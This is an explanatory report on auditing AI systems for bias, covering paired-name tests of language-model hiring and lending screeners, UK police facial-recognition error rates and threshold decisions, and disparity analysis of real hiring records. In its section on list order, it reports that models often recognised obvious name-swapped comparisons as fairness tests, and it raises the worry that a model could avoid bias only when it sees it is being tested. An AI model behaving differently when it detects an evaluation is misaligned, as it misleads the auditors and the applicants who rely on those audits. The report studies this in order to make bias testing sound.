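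In lending, Black applicants got ratings 0.045 points higher than white applicants with the same file (95% interval 0.016 to 0.074). Chance would produce a difference that large about 0.3% of the time. This was one of 36 comparisons, so it wasn't a clear finding, though it would have been if it were the study's only comparison.

A result that isn't significant may mean that there is no bias, or that the test was too weak to find it. According to *Minimal But Conditional* (2026), studies of résumé screening rarely confirm that their method can detect bias. Vohra and Ravikiran calculated the smallest difference each of their tests would detect 80% of the time, which is about 2.8 times the test's standard error. This limit was 0.064 points for hiring ratings and initially 0.251 places for hiring rankings. The ranking limit was nearly four times the largest ranking disparity in the the earlier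 study they were checking, which was about charitable aid.

They also planted disparities of known size in the triage rankings to see whether their analysis would recover them. It estimated a planted disparity of 0.50 as 0.48, one of 0.25 as 0.19, and one of 0.10 as 0.08. The interval for the smallest included zero, so the analysis could easily have missed a real disparity of that size. Planting disparities checks the statistics, but not whether the models associate the names with the intended groups. If a model doesn't link a name with being Black, the test will find no racial gap however well the analysis works.

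The strongest evidence for a lack of bias comes from an equivalence test. Researchers choose a difference that would matter, called the margin, and test whether the data rule out a difference that large. Vohra and Ravikiran took their margins from the charitable aid study, which had found that models rated Black applicants 0.090 points higher and ranked Asian applicants 0.067 places lower than white applicants.

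In hiring, Black applicants got ratings 0.047 points higher, with a standard error of 0.023. The upper limit is 0.047 + 1.645 × 0.023, or about 0.084, just inside the margin. The multiplier of 1.645 leaves a 5% chance of wrongly ruling out an effect as large as the margin. For the hiring rankings, the researchers had to add 12,000 ranked applications before they could rule out a penalty for Black applicants of more than 0.052 places. They reported these applications separately because they decided to add them after seeing the first result. They could not rule out a penalty as large as the margin in the lending or triage rankings.

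An effect below these margins could still be harmful. The margins are effect sizes from an earlier study and aren't based on how much a lower rating or rank would harm an applicant.

### How far the two studies conflict

Neither study found that a later model penalised Black-coded names in hiring. One found that seven later models favoured Black-coded names. The other found no racial gap, though its hiring ratings leaned slightly towards Black applicants in four of the five models.

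Much of the remaining difference comes from sensitivity. When a model accepts half of all applicants, the standard deviation of its decisions is 50 percentage points, so a gap of one percentage point is 0.02 standard deviations. The detection limit for hiring ratings in Vohra and Ravikiran's test was 0.05 standard deviations. Among the later models that Gao and colleagues tested, only Llama-3.1-8B had a racial gap larger than that. The comparison is rough, since one study measured ratings and the other decisions, but it shows how both studies could be right.

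The yes-or-no decisions are harder to reconcile. Vohra and Ravikiran found a hiring gap of 0.2 points in favour of white applicants, with an interval from 0.5 points in favour of white applicants to 0.2 points in favour of Black applicants. That seems to exclude the one-point advantage for Black-coded names that Gao and colleagues found in several models, including Qwen3.5-397B, the only model in both studies.

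The interval is less informative than it looks. The models made 600 of these decisions for each race, so a gap of 0.2 points amounts to a single decision. There were only twelve hiring profiles, and probably almost all of them were either clearly good enough or clearly not. A slight preference can change a yes-or-no decision only when the applicant is borderline. Gao and colleagues used thousands of combinations of applicant and job, which made a slight preference easier to detect.

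A third study also suggests that yes-or-no decisions can hide small effects. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) tested four models on 210 résumés and found that numerical scores generally reflected changes in qualifications better than pass-or-fail decisions did. It found little or no bias based on names, including against Indian surnames associated with protected castes.

The evidence points to a small preference for Black-coded names in some later models, but it may not extend to other models. Running the 24,024 pairs through Vohra and Ravikiran's five models would show how much of the disagreement comes from the applications and how much from the models.

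### List order and models that recognise a test

When a model compares several applicants, their order can affect the result. Vohra and Ravikiran found that being listed first improved an applicant's position by 0.11 places in a ranking of four. This was 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 for the largest effect of race or sex, although the data aren't enough to establish which effect is really larger. Roy and colleagues also found that the order of two résumés significantly affected which one a model chose.

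If a tester always put the Black-coded name second, a preference for the first applicant would look like racial bias. Testers can avoid this by rotating the order so that each group appears equally often in each position. This protects the measurement, but in a real hiring system the same preference would still disadvantage whoever is listed last.

The rest of the test design needs the same care, including how names are assigned to applications. Vohra and Ravikiran reworded their instructions to test whether wording mattered, and in one version Black applicants' ratings appeared to fall 0.32 points behind White applicants'. The gap arose because they had given the Black-coded names in that part of the study to weaker applications, which averaged 2.96 under the original wording, against 3.39 for those with White-coded names. When they compared the same applications, the difference shrank to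 0.01 points.

A model may also recognise that it is being tested for bias. The purpose is easy to guess when four identical applications appear under names associated with different races. In a new session, Vohra and Ravikiran showed the models their earlier requests and asked what each had been for. The models identified this obvious kind of comparison as a fairness test every time when choosing from a list of possible purposes, and 89% of the time when answering in their own words.

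A company could conclude from such a test that its model was fair when the model had only learned to avoid bias in obvious tests. The models in this study tied all four applicants every time the applications were identical. But they also tied them every time the only difference was a hobby or a neighbourhood, so the ties don't show that the models had a hidden racial preference. The models may have tied the applicants simply because the applications were the same and the instructions allowed ties.

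To get around this, Vohra and Ravikiran disguised the comparison by mixing applications of different quality, and rotated the names so that each group got strong and weak applications equally often. When the models described the comparisons in their own words, they called only 2% of them fairness tests. When "a test of fairness" was on a list of options, they chose it for 70% of the disguised comparisons, but also for 74% of similar comparisons in which race and sex didn't vary, so the list itself seems to have prompted the answer.

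When the models received one applicant at a time, as in Gao and colleagues' study, their responses never mentioned unprompted that the request was a fairness test. This makes it less likely that test recognition explains the preference for Black-coded names in Gao and colleagues' study, though that study used different prompts and mostly different models.

### From the test to a working system

A name can suggest education, income and citizenship as well as race, as Keita and colleagues point out. If a model rates an applicant lower because it associates their name with poverty, the difference in treatment is still real, but it may not affect a Black applicant whose name suggests a wealthy background. Many people also have names that reveal little about their race, so the average effect of distinctive names may overstate the effect on the whole group.

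Real applications contain many signals of a person's group besides the name. Keita and colleagues made twelve versions of each of 2,484 anonymised résumés, varying names, pronouns, memberships and descriptive words, so that a woman might be "empathetic" and a man "decisive". All five models they tested estimated average salaries about 1% to 3% higher for the male versions.

The researchers then gave both sexes the same descriptive words for 300 résumés. Using a man's name, title and pronouns still raised the salary estimate in three of four models acting as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four acting as a senior expert. Where this effect was detectable, it explained between a third and three-fifths of the salary gap. The descriptive words accounted for the rest, which a test that changed only names would have missed.

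An accent can reveal a speaker's group before they give a name. *The Voice Behind the Words* (2026) examined the answers that speech models gave to people with six accents. In one model, LFM2-Audio, answers to speakers with a Southern British accent scored 0.59 points higher for helpfulness than answers to speakers with an Eastern European accent. In another, Qwen3-Omni, the widest gap between accents was 0.14 points. The models were about equally polite to everyone, so a test for rudeness alone would have missed the differences. But when a language model chose the best and worst answers from groups of them, the results for the other accents didn't differ significantly from those for mainstream US English. The evidence of accent bias therefore depends partly on how the answers are scored.

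The group a model favors can depend on what the model is asked to decide. In Gao and colleagues' test, GPT-4o-mini's callback rate was 1.85 points higher for women than for men. In Keita and colleagues' test, the same model, acting as an ordinary recruiter, estimated salaries $899 higher for men. The descriptive words may explain much of the difference between these results, but a company that uses one model for both screening and pay needs to test both uses.

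Invented applications and short prompts also differ from what a working system receives. Keita and colleagues describe an experiment by Karvonen and Marks (2025) in which simple instructions to avoid bias stopped working once the prompt included realistic context. Interview rates were then up to 12 percentage points higher for Black and female applicants. That difference is several times the largest racial gap in the table above.

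Some results do hold up when conditions change. Wharton's *The Complexities of Auditing Large Language Models* describes a hiring study in which gaps of a few points persisted when researchers reworded the prompts, removed the interview transcripts or changed the racial makeup of the school district. The paper still recommends that companies test a model for the specific use they have in mind.

A result is easier to interpret if testers also make a change that has nothing to do with group membership. *Small Changes, Large Consequences* (2025) found that models used to search for suitable résumés could react as much to such changes as to signs of race or sex. If changing a hobby reorders the applicants as much as changing a name does, the system may be fragile in general, and removing names would not fix most of the problem.

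The second check is whether the system can do its job. Webster (2025), in *Fairness Is Not Enough*, tested eight AI platforms and found that several that seemed relatively unbiased couldn't tell relevant experience from irrelevant experience. A screener that accepts everyone shows no gap between groups but is useless to an employer. GPT-3.5-turbo came close to this, calling back 91% of applicants. In about half of the pairs where it rejected at least one version of an application, it accepted the other.

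### When a result expires

Even a realistic test shows how a model behaved on a particular date. Facchini first ran the startup test in September 2025, giving four models the same pitch from founders who differed in name and university. A year later, only one of the models, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, was still available in the same way under the same name.

The repeat test sent GPT-4.1 exactly the same text, but its preference for founders from elite universities had shrunk by about a fifth and its preference for French names had disappeared. Changes this large across the nine effects Facchini measured would arise by chance about once in 200 times, although no single change was significant after correction with names as the unit of analysis. In a third run five weeks later, the university preference was almost the same as in the second.

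There is no record of which model produced the 2025 responses, and one rerun isn't enough to show how much results normally vary. Claude Fable 5.1's preference for elite universities grew from 0.71 to 0.88 standard deviations over the same five weeks, and Facchini can't say whether the model really changed.

All 16 runs, across five companies' models, favoured founders from elite universities, so the 2025 result would have predicted the direction of that preference a year later, though not its size. But the racial gap in hiring changed direction between OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o-mini.

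A bias can also move to a part of the decision that the original test didn't measure. Among founders who got funding, DeepSeek's older model gave those from elite universities about €30,000 more than the rest, while its successor gave them about €9,000 more. But the gap in the chance of getting any funding grew from 7 to 33 percentage points.

The companies that run the models control these changes. Since 8 October 2026, Google has answered requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash with Gemini 3.8 Flash. Facchini found that Google disclosed the switch in a list of changes on its website but not in the model's responses. OpenAI and Mistral each gave three months' notice before retiring a model in the study, although their general policies were to give six. Because an annual test could be out of date within weeks, an employer relying on test results needs to record which version it tested and repeat the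 test when that version changes.

### What a paired test proves

A gap that remains after these checks shows that the group signal changed decisions for those applications, with that prompt and that version of the model. Such causal evidence is hard to get from the records of real applicants, because the applicants differ in so many other ways. The tester doesn't need to know how the model works or whether anyone meant it to discriminate.

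Finding no gap proves less than finding one, even in a large test. GPT-oss-120b made different decisions on the two copies in 2,803 pairs, or nearly 12% of them, but each group came out ahead almost equally often. Some of those applicants may have lost a callback because of their name, while others gained one. Some of the differences may also be random, since a temperature of zero doesn't guarantee identical answers. To distinguish the effect of names from random variation, the testers would have had to submit the same application twice under the same name and count how often the decision changed.

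A paired test that changes only names also won't detect neutral-looking rules, such as a penalty for career breaks. When the two applicants in a pair get different decisions, the test doesn't show which decision was wrong. If a model calls back Emily and rejects Lakisha with the same résumé, it has treated them unequally, but it may have either rejected a capable applicant or accepted an unsuitable one. To find out which, the tester needs cases where the right answer is already known.

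## Tests that compare error rates between groups

Face recognition is one of the easiest kinds of AI to test against known answers. A tester photographs each volunteer several times, and so knows which pictures show the same person. If the software matches pictures of two different people, it has made a mistake, and the tester can compare how often this happens in each group.

### How a face search works

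Suppose a detective wants to identify a man in a still from a shop's security camera. The still is the probe image. The software compares it with every photograph in a database and gives each one a similarity score. It returns the photographs that score above a chosen threshold as candidates, highest score first, and a person decides whether any of them shows the man.

If the database contains a photograph of the man, the software may fail to return it, which is a missed match. If he isn't in the database, every candidate it returns is a false match. The detective usually doesn't know whether he is in the database, so he can't tell whether an empty result is a miss or the right answer. Testers know because they decide whose photographs go in. They run some searches with a second photograph of the volunteer in the database and others without it.

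The searches with the photograph taken out give the false positive identification rate:

searches that return at least one candidate ÷ all searches for people who are not in the database

The true positive identification rate is the share of the other searches that return the right person. Raising the threshold lowers both rates, so police get fewer false matches but miss more of the people they are looking for.

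### Gender Shades and the NIST tests

Buolamwini and Gebru's *Gender Shades* (2018) made comparisons of this kind famous. They gave three companies' software photographs of 1,270 members of parliament and checked whether it correctly identified each face as a man's or a woman's. The highest error rate for any company's software was 34.7% on darker-skinned women, compared with 0.8% on lighter-skinned men. The study didn't measure false matches, because the software was guessing people's sex, not recognising who they were. But it prompted the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to compare face-matching software across groups, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. In December 2019 NIST published results for 189 algorithms. When the task was to decide whether two photographs showed the same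 person, false matches were often 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white ones, depending on the algorithm.

Large ratios persist in newer software. CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026) reports that in March 2025 even the best-performing system produced 358 times as many false matches for women over 65 from West Africa as for men between 35 and 50 from Eastern Europe. CaraComp sells face-comparison software and takes the figure from the Federation of American Scientists. The figure probably comes from NIST's continuing tests, which group people in this way. The ratio compares two extremes and does not show how common the errors are. If the men's rate were one in a million, the women's would be about one in 2,800.

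### The test of Britain's police database

All UK police forces can search the Police National Database's photographs of people taken into custody. The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, reports about 19 million images and about 25,000 searches a month in its *Summary* (2025) of a test it commissioned. Wilding and Milmo found in *Hundreds of thousands of innocent people on police databases* that many of the people photographed were never charged with a crime.

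The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes a test of 2020 facial search software from the company Cognitec. The laboratory, which is Britain's national measurement institute, tested the software on 401 volunteers, mostly actors and film extras, with some teenage police cadets. The volunteers posed for custody-style pictures, took selfies and were photographed indoors and outdoors. The testers added their pictures to about 180,000 real custody photographs, divided equally between Asian, Black and white men and women. They ran 3,513 searches for volunteers who were in the database and 3,914 for volunteers whose photographs they had left out.

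With no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. But it also returns somebody when the right person isn't in the database, so police need to know how the error rates change as the threshold rises. The table converts the laboratory's percentages into errors per 10,000 searches. The first column of results covers people who are in the database, and the others cover people who aren't.

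| Threshold | Missed matches | False matches, everyone | White | Asian | Black | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 810 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 260 | 20 | 0 | 20 | 60 | 120 |
| 0.80 | 100 | 270 | 4 | 400 | 550 | 990 |
| 0.75 | 50 | 1,310 | 240 | 1,860 | 2,370 | 3,850 |
| 0.70 | 20 | 3,260 | 1,160 | 4,370 | 5,100 | 7,160 |

At a threshold of 0.80, the false positive identification rate was 0.04% for white volunteers, 4.0% for Asian volunteers and 5.5% for Black volunteers. The rate was 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men.

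The ratio of false matches between groups depends heavily on the threshold. Black volunteers had about 138 times as many false matches as white volunteers at 0.80, but only about four times as many at 0.70. A police force that lowered its threshold from 0.80 to 0.70 could therefore report a much smaller ratio, even though Black people would get nine times as many false matches as before. Anyone who quotes a ratio should also give the counts.

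The ratio of 138 is also very uncertain. The standard error of the white volunteers' rate is 0.04 points, the same as the rate itself. The two are equal when one person accounts for all of a group's false matches, and the breakdown by sex suggests that this person was one of the 82 white women. If she had drawn none, the ratio would have been infinite. The evidence that the rates differ is much stronger. The 95% interval for Black women runs from about 480 to 1,500 false matches per 10,000 searches, far above any plausible rate for white volunteers.

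Women had a higher rate than men overall, 3.8% against 1.5%, but most of the gap came from Black women. Asian women had a lower rate than Asian men, though that difference wasn't significant.

At 0.90 there were no false matches, but the rate of missed matches differed between groups. The software failed to find 13% of the Black volunteers who were in the database, 9% of the white ones and 2% of the Asian ones. A missed match does little harm to the person in the probe image, who may even benefit. The harm falls on the victim of the crime and on anyone the offender goes on to hurt.

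A false match in this kind of search also mostly affects a stranger in the database who looks like the person in the probe image and usually belongs to the same group. The National Physical Laboratory estimated that, if the probe images reflected the people whom police arrest, Asian and Black people would make up about 56% of the top false candidates at a threshold of 0.70, although they accounted for about 18% of the arrests. The real proportion would be different, because the test database had equal numbers from each group and the police database doesn't.

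The police database is also about 100 times larger than the one in the test, so each search has many more chances to return a lookalike. If every stored photograph had the same small, independent chance of causing a false match, a rate of 0.04% in the test would become about 4% in the full database. Blurred security footage lowers the rate, because poor images tend to score lower against everyone, including the right person. The test is therefore good evidence that the software treats groups differently, but it doesn't reliably show how many false matches police get.

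### A threshold raised and lowered again

Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, more than a year before the public did. Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, describe what followed, using documents from the National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces. The council ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias but also cut the share of searches returning a possible match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the next month the council reversed the order.

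The Home Office published the test on 4 December 2025. The ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, had heard about the bias only the week before, according to its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), and called it "disappointing" that nobody had told it sooner.

Neither the Home Office nor the council would tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold police were using. The Home Office reports that the software found the right person in over 99% of test searches at the police's setting. A threshold of 0.85 achieved only 97.4%, so the police setting was probably around 0.80 or lower, where the gaps between groups are large. The official summary says the bias occurs in "a limited set of circumstances". That is a fair description if it means searches for people who aren't in the database, but police can't tell which searches those are.

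### The argument over lost leads

At 25,000 searches a month, a fall from 56% to 14% means about 10,500 fewer searches with a possible match. Forces saw these as lost leads, and some of them surely were. The Home Office's *Police use of facial recognition factsheet* (2023) cites a South Wales Police study in which identifying someone typically took minutes with face recognition and around fourteen days without it. The factsheet also describes the case of Craig Walters, who attacked a woman after following her off a bus. Police arrested him within 48 hours with the help of face recognition, and he went to prison for life. A threshold that misses a man like him does serious harm.

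But a possible match is only useful if it has a reasonable chance of being right. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review retrospective facial search* counted 81 positive matches from 4,006 searches of two databases, or about 2%. If results in England were similar, most searches that returned possible matches returned only wrong ones, both before and after the change. The Scottish figure may be too low because it depends on officers recording the outcome of each match.

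The fall from 56% to 14% doesn't show how many of the 10,500 lost results contained the right person, which is the crucial number. In the laboratory, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 lost about seven correct matches in every hundred. The loss was probably greater with real security footage. Police could have measured it by rerunning searches from solved cases at both thresholds.

They also had settings in between. In the laboratory, raising the setting from 0.80 to 0.85 removed more than 90% of the false matches and missed only 160 more people per 10,000 searches. The best compromise for real footage may be at a different setting, but testers could look for it in the same way.

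Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Metropolitan Police's use of face recognition, asked whether the technology "only becomes useful if users accept racial and gender biases". There is some evidence that it can be useful without them. The National Physical Laboratory had earlier tested a different algorithm, made by NEC, for the Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police. The Office of the Police Chief Scientific Adviser's *Operational testing of facial recognition technology* reports that the laboratory found no variation between groups in retrospective searches. So some of the speed that South Wales Police reported may not have depended on the biased software.

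### Whether human review fixes the problem

The strongest argument for the police is that they don't arrest anyone on the software's match alone. A trained operator compares the faces, an investigating officer checks the match again, and the rules require other evidence before anyone acts on it. The National Physical Laboratory tested only the software, so the false match rates it found measure how often the software suggests a wrong match. Reviewers may reject nearly all of those suggestions.

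Even very good review would leave much of the disparity in place. Suppose reviewers reject 95% of false matches in every group. At a threshold of 0.80, the 550 false matches per 10,000 searches for Black people would fall to about 28, and the four for white people would fall to 0.2. Far fewer people would be at risk, but the ratio between the groups would still be 138 to 1. To close the gap, reviewers would have to be much better at spotting false matches of Black people than of white people. Spotting false matches is also harder than it sounds, because the software has picked the faces most like the probe image from among millions.

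When the Home Office published the test, it asked the police inspectorate for England and Wales, HMICFRS, to examine how forces used the system. HMICFRS reported on 11 November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which draws on The Guardian's coverage, says some investigators didn't know that a match was only intelligence and not evidence. Some acted on matches without enough further checks, and in a small number of cases this led to "inappropriate investigative action". Officers also uploaded blurred images and images with several faces. Forces had kept custody photographs they should have deleted, which exposes people who shouldn't be in the database to false matches.

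These findings show that a force can't assume every match gets the checks the rules describe, though they don't show that review usually fails. The argument for keeping a low threshold relied on those checks.

In 2025 the inspectorate itself urged forces to "fully exploit" retrospective face recognition and to check images against the databases before closing any investigation, according to Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT* (2025). CaraComp, citing the inspectorate, reports that police ran 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026 and that 74% returned at least one possible match. That is well above the 56% from before the brief change in 2024, so police had probably not gone back to the stricter setting.

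### The replacement algorithm

The Home Office has bought a new algorithm from Idemia. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) reports a test of it with the same volunteers. The algorithm uses a different scoring scale. The lowest score for a correct match was 3,981 and the highest for a false match was 3,051, so any threshold between the two gave no errors of either kind and no gap between groups.

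This result is much better than the old software's, but the test was small. It included 60 Black women, and none had a false match at these settings. By the rule of three, the false match rate for Black women could still be as high as 5%. A database of 19 million faces will also contain closer lookalikes than one of 180,000, which may close the gap between the two sets of scores.

The new algorithm also makes more errors for some groups at lower thresholds, though the differences are smaller. When its overall false match rate was 2.0%, the rate was 2.4% for Black volunteers and 1.5% for white volunteers. The old software, at an overall rate of 2.7%, had rates of 5.5% for Black volunteers and 0.04% for white volunteers. When the testers lowered the new algorithm's threshold until its overall rate was 5%, the rate was 9.1% for Black women and 3.2% for white women.

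The laboratory found no significant difference by ethnicity at that setting, although it did find one by age. Its criteria count a system as equitable if the variation between groups is not statistically significant, which makes it easier for a system to pass a small test than a large one. For example, at a threshold of 0.85, the old software produced 120 false matches per 10,000 searches for Black women and none for white women, but the laboratory judged the variation too small to be significant. An equivalence test would be a better standard.

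A Home Office spokesperson told Wilding and Boffey that the new algorithm "has no statistically significant bias". The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the Idemia test is more careful, stating only that some settings show no significant variation. It leaves police free to change the setting later as "a matter of operational policy". If forces find that a strict threshold returns too few leads from blurred footage, they will have to decide, as in 2024, whether to loosen it.

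The Home Office planned to trial the new algorithm in police work in early 2026 and expected it to enter service that year. The inspectorate's November report still described an algorithm that was more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, which suggests police were using the old one during the inspection. It is unclear whether they have switched since. On 4 November the government promised an independent watchdog for police use of the technology, in the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026).

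### What "no reported wrongful arrests" proves

As of November 2025, police forces had reported no wrongful arrests resulting from searches of the database, according to the documents that Wilding and Boffey saw. The local officials who oversee police forces accepted that there was no evidence of harm in any individual case, but their association, the APCC (2025), called this "more by luck than design".

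The absence of reports is reassuring only if forces would have noticed and reported a wrongful arrest. Suppose there had been ten wrongful arrests, each with a 10% chance of being traced to a face search and reported. The chance of no reports would be 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. If each had a 50% chance of being reported, the chance of no reports would be about 0.1%. How much the absence of reports shows therefore depends on how well forces keep records.

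The records are probably poor. Police don't always log their use of face recognition, according to CaraComp's account of the inspection. Without a log, an officer reviewing a mistaken arrest may not discover that it began with a false match, and the person arrested is even less likely to find out.

A count of wrongful arrests also leaves out other consequences of a false match. Police may question someone, visit their home or look into their movements, and then drop the matter. Nobody knows how many people police have questioned because of a false match from the database. The Metropolitan Police's live cameras, which are a different system, wrongly identified Shaun Thompson, an anti-knife-crime campaigner. Officers didn't arrest him, but he says they detained him for half an hour while he proved who he was.

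Wilding and Boffey suggest that police could have misidentified thousands of suspects, since forces ran more than half a million searches between 2018 and 2024. The software may well have returned thousands of wrong candidates, but we can't tell from the number of searches how many of those candidates the reviewers accepted. To find out, forces would have to record the outcome of every possible match, including those that reviewers rejected and those where police questioned the person and let them go, along with each person's ethnicity, sex and age.

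## Disparities in the records of real decisions

A log of what police did after each face search would provide evidence that no laboratory test can. Employers, lenders and hospitals often have similar logs already, because their software stores every case it scores. Researchers can use these logs to look for disparities among real applicants, under the settings the organisation actually used. They can also see the effect of neutral-looking rules, which a test that changes only names would miss.

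Investigators who use records of real decisions can't control who applies. Men and women may have applied for different jobs, with different experience, in different years. If their outcomes differ, investigators still have to work out how much of the gap comes from the system.

Records also leave out people who never got as far as a decision. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) examined about 497,000 records from Barcelona's public employment agency, where staff search a commercial platform for candidates and draw up shortlists for employers. The platform let staff filter people by sex and age, but nobody recorded when they did so or whom the searches excluded. People aged 55 and over make up 15.6% of the city's workforce, but the records contained practically none of them. They may not have registered, the searches may have filtered them out, or someone may have removed them when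 preparing the data.

### The impact ratio and the four-fifths rule

The usual measure of a disparity in hiring records is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group with the highest one. The imaginary screener flagged 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women for interview, so the women's impact ratio is 0.3 / 0.5, or 0.6.

Under the four-fifths rule, from the 1978 US hiring guidelines, an impact ratio below 0.8 is a sign of adverse impact. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law on job discrimination, has called the rule "merely a rule of thumb", as Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) note in *Auditing the Audits*.

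The ratio doesn't show whether the gap could be due to chance. For that, analysts commonly use the two-proportion z-test, which divides the gap in selection rates by its standard error, assuming that both groups really had the same chance of selection:

*z* = (*s*₁ − *s*₂) / √[*p*(1 − *p*)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)]

Here *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the two groups' selection rates, *n*₁ and *n*₂ are their numbers of applicants, and *p* is the selection rate for both groups combined. The screener flagged 80 of 200 people, so *p* is 0.4. The standard error is √(0.4 × 0.6 × 0.02), or 0.069, and *z* is 0.2 / 0.069, or 2.9. Chance alone would produce a *z* beyond 1.96 in either direction 5% of the time, and one beyond 2.9 about 0.4%. The screener therefore has an adverse impact on women by both tests.

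The four-fifths rule gives odd results when selection rates are very high or very low. If software accepts 98% of men and 90% of women, the impact ratio is 0.92, well above the 0.8 threshold, although women are five times as likely to be rejected. If it accepts 2% of men and 1% of women, the ratio is 0.5, well below the threshold, although the gap is one percentage point.

The EEOC has proposed rescinding the guidelines that contain the rule, as Maurer (2026) reports in *Disparate Impact Shift Puts HR in a Compliance 'Gray Area'*. That could change the legal consequences of a low ratio, but not how the ratio is calculated. The law firm Ogletree Deakins describes adverse-impact analysis as a statistical method, not itself a theory of discrimination.

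### Four million job applications

The largest study of this kind, *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), covers about 4.2 million applications that software from the company pymetrics screened for 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. Pymetrics provided the records under an agreement that let it remove confidential information but not block publication.

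Applicants played 12 or 16 online games meant to measure traits such as processing speed, altruism and willingness to take risks. For each employer, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 current staff in a role from random people in its database. The model gave each applicant a score between 0 and 1 and recommended the roughly 58% who scored above 0.5. The average position drew 2,404 applications, so an employer was unlikely to look at anyone the model hadn't recommended.

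With all positions pooled, the models recommended 58.3% of applications from white people, 56.8% from Hispanic people, 53.3% from Asian people and 52.5% from Black people. The impact ratio for Black applicants was 0.90, which passes the four-fifths rule. The gap was certainly not due to chance, since *z* is about 41 with roughly 155,000 applications from Black people and 640,000 from white people. Researchers at pymetrics had also analysed pooled results and found nothing that would prompt scrutiny under US guidelines.

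But the guidelines are meant to apply job by job, and Bommasani and colleagues got a quite different result when they analysed each position separately. Of the 1,746 positions, 772 had enough data to analyse for Black applicants. Of these, 136 had both an impact ratio below 0.8 and a statistically significant gap. After correction for testing so many positions, 82 remained, or 10.6% of the 772.

Those positions received 25.9% of all applications from Black people, and 30.7% of Black applicants applied to at least one of them. (The researchers' Stanford HAI summary, *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, gives 26% as the share of applicants instead of applications.) After correction, 47 of 883 positions showed adverse impact for Asian applicants, and four of 877 did for white applicants. Gaps between men and women were much rarer.

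### How pooling hides a disparity

Suppose a vendor screens applicants for four jobs. In three of them it treats Black and white applicants alike, and in the fourth it recommends Black applicants half as often as white applicants.

| | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job 1 | 60 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 1.00 |
| Job 2 | 60 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 1.00 |
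| Job 3 | 60 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 1.00 |
| Job 4 | 30 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 0.50 |
| All four jobs | 210 of 400 | 240 of 400 | 0.88 |

The pooled ratio passes because the three equal jobs dilute the gap in the fourth. Pooling seems to have diluted a gap at pymetrics too. Bommasani and colleagues calculated that the models for the affected positions would have recommended another 11,513 applications from Black people if they had recommended Black applicants at the same rate as the most favoured group. Those positions received 39,986 applications from Black people, so the average gap was about 29 percentage points. Spread over all applications from Black people, it is about seven.

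Pooling can also hide gaps that run in opposite directions. Stanford HAI gives the example of a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs. Opposing gaps probably explain less of the pymetrics result, because so few positions showed adverse impact against white applicants.

In other cases, pooling data creates a disparity. The University of California, Berkeley, admitted about 44% of the men and 35% of the women who applied for graduate study in 1973. Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell (1975), in *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions*, found that few departments admitted women at a significantly lower rate than men. Women had tended to apply to departments that rejected most applicants of either sex.

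The right level of analysis is usually the one at which somebody makes the decision, which was the department at Berkeley and the model for a position at pymetrics. The choice isn't always that obvious. In the Barcelona records, women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that wasn't significant. But for jobs paying €15,000 to €24,000, staff shortlisted 7.43% of women and 9.45% of men, an impact ratio of 0.786. For jobs paying more than that, the ratio was 0.829. Only the first ratio falls below the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8, although the gaps are nearly the same size. The overall shortlisting gap also narrowed from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022, a change that an average over the five years would hide.

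Dividing records more finely makes each group smaller and adds comparisons, so an analyst should choose the divisions in advance and correct for the number of comparisons, as Bommasani and colleagues did.

### What the pymetrics records leave open

About 60% of the applicants in the pymetrics records had no race on file. Bommasani and colleagues had to leave out positions with fewer than 30 applicants who gave their race, so they expect that they undercounted adverse impact. They are right about the number of people affected, but the impact ratios could be wrong in either direction if the applicants who gave their race did better or worse than those who didn't. Some employers didn't let pymetrics ask about race at all, which removes whole positions from the analysis but doesn't distort the ratios for the ones that remain.

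The cause of the gaps is also unknown. The games contained no names, schools or hobbies, and pymetrics tried to remove disparities from every model. Outside researchers whom the company paid to inspect seven models confirmed that it built them to avoid adverse impact. The gaps may have arisen because job applicants differed from the people on whom the company had checked the model. A model can pass a test on one set of people and still produce a gap with another, so records are worth examining even after a careful test.

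The researchers also had no measure of who would have done the jobs well and didn't know whom the employers eventually hired. The results come from one vendor with an unusual method, so they don't show how common adverse impact is in software that reads résumés.

The records made it possible to follow the same person across employers, which a single employer could not do. Of the people who applied for four positions, 10% were not recommended for any of them. If each model had rejected people independently at the average rate of 42%, the figure would have been about 3%. Most of the games were the same for every position, and pymetrics reused a person's results for 330 days, so a poor result carried over from one application to the next. This is not in itself a disparity between groups, but if the games put a group at a disadvantage, its members could face that disadvantage wherever they applied.

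### New York City's bias audits

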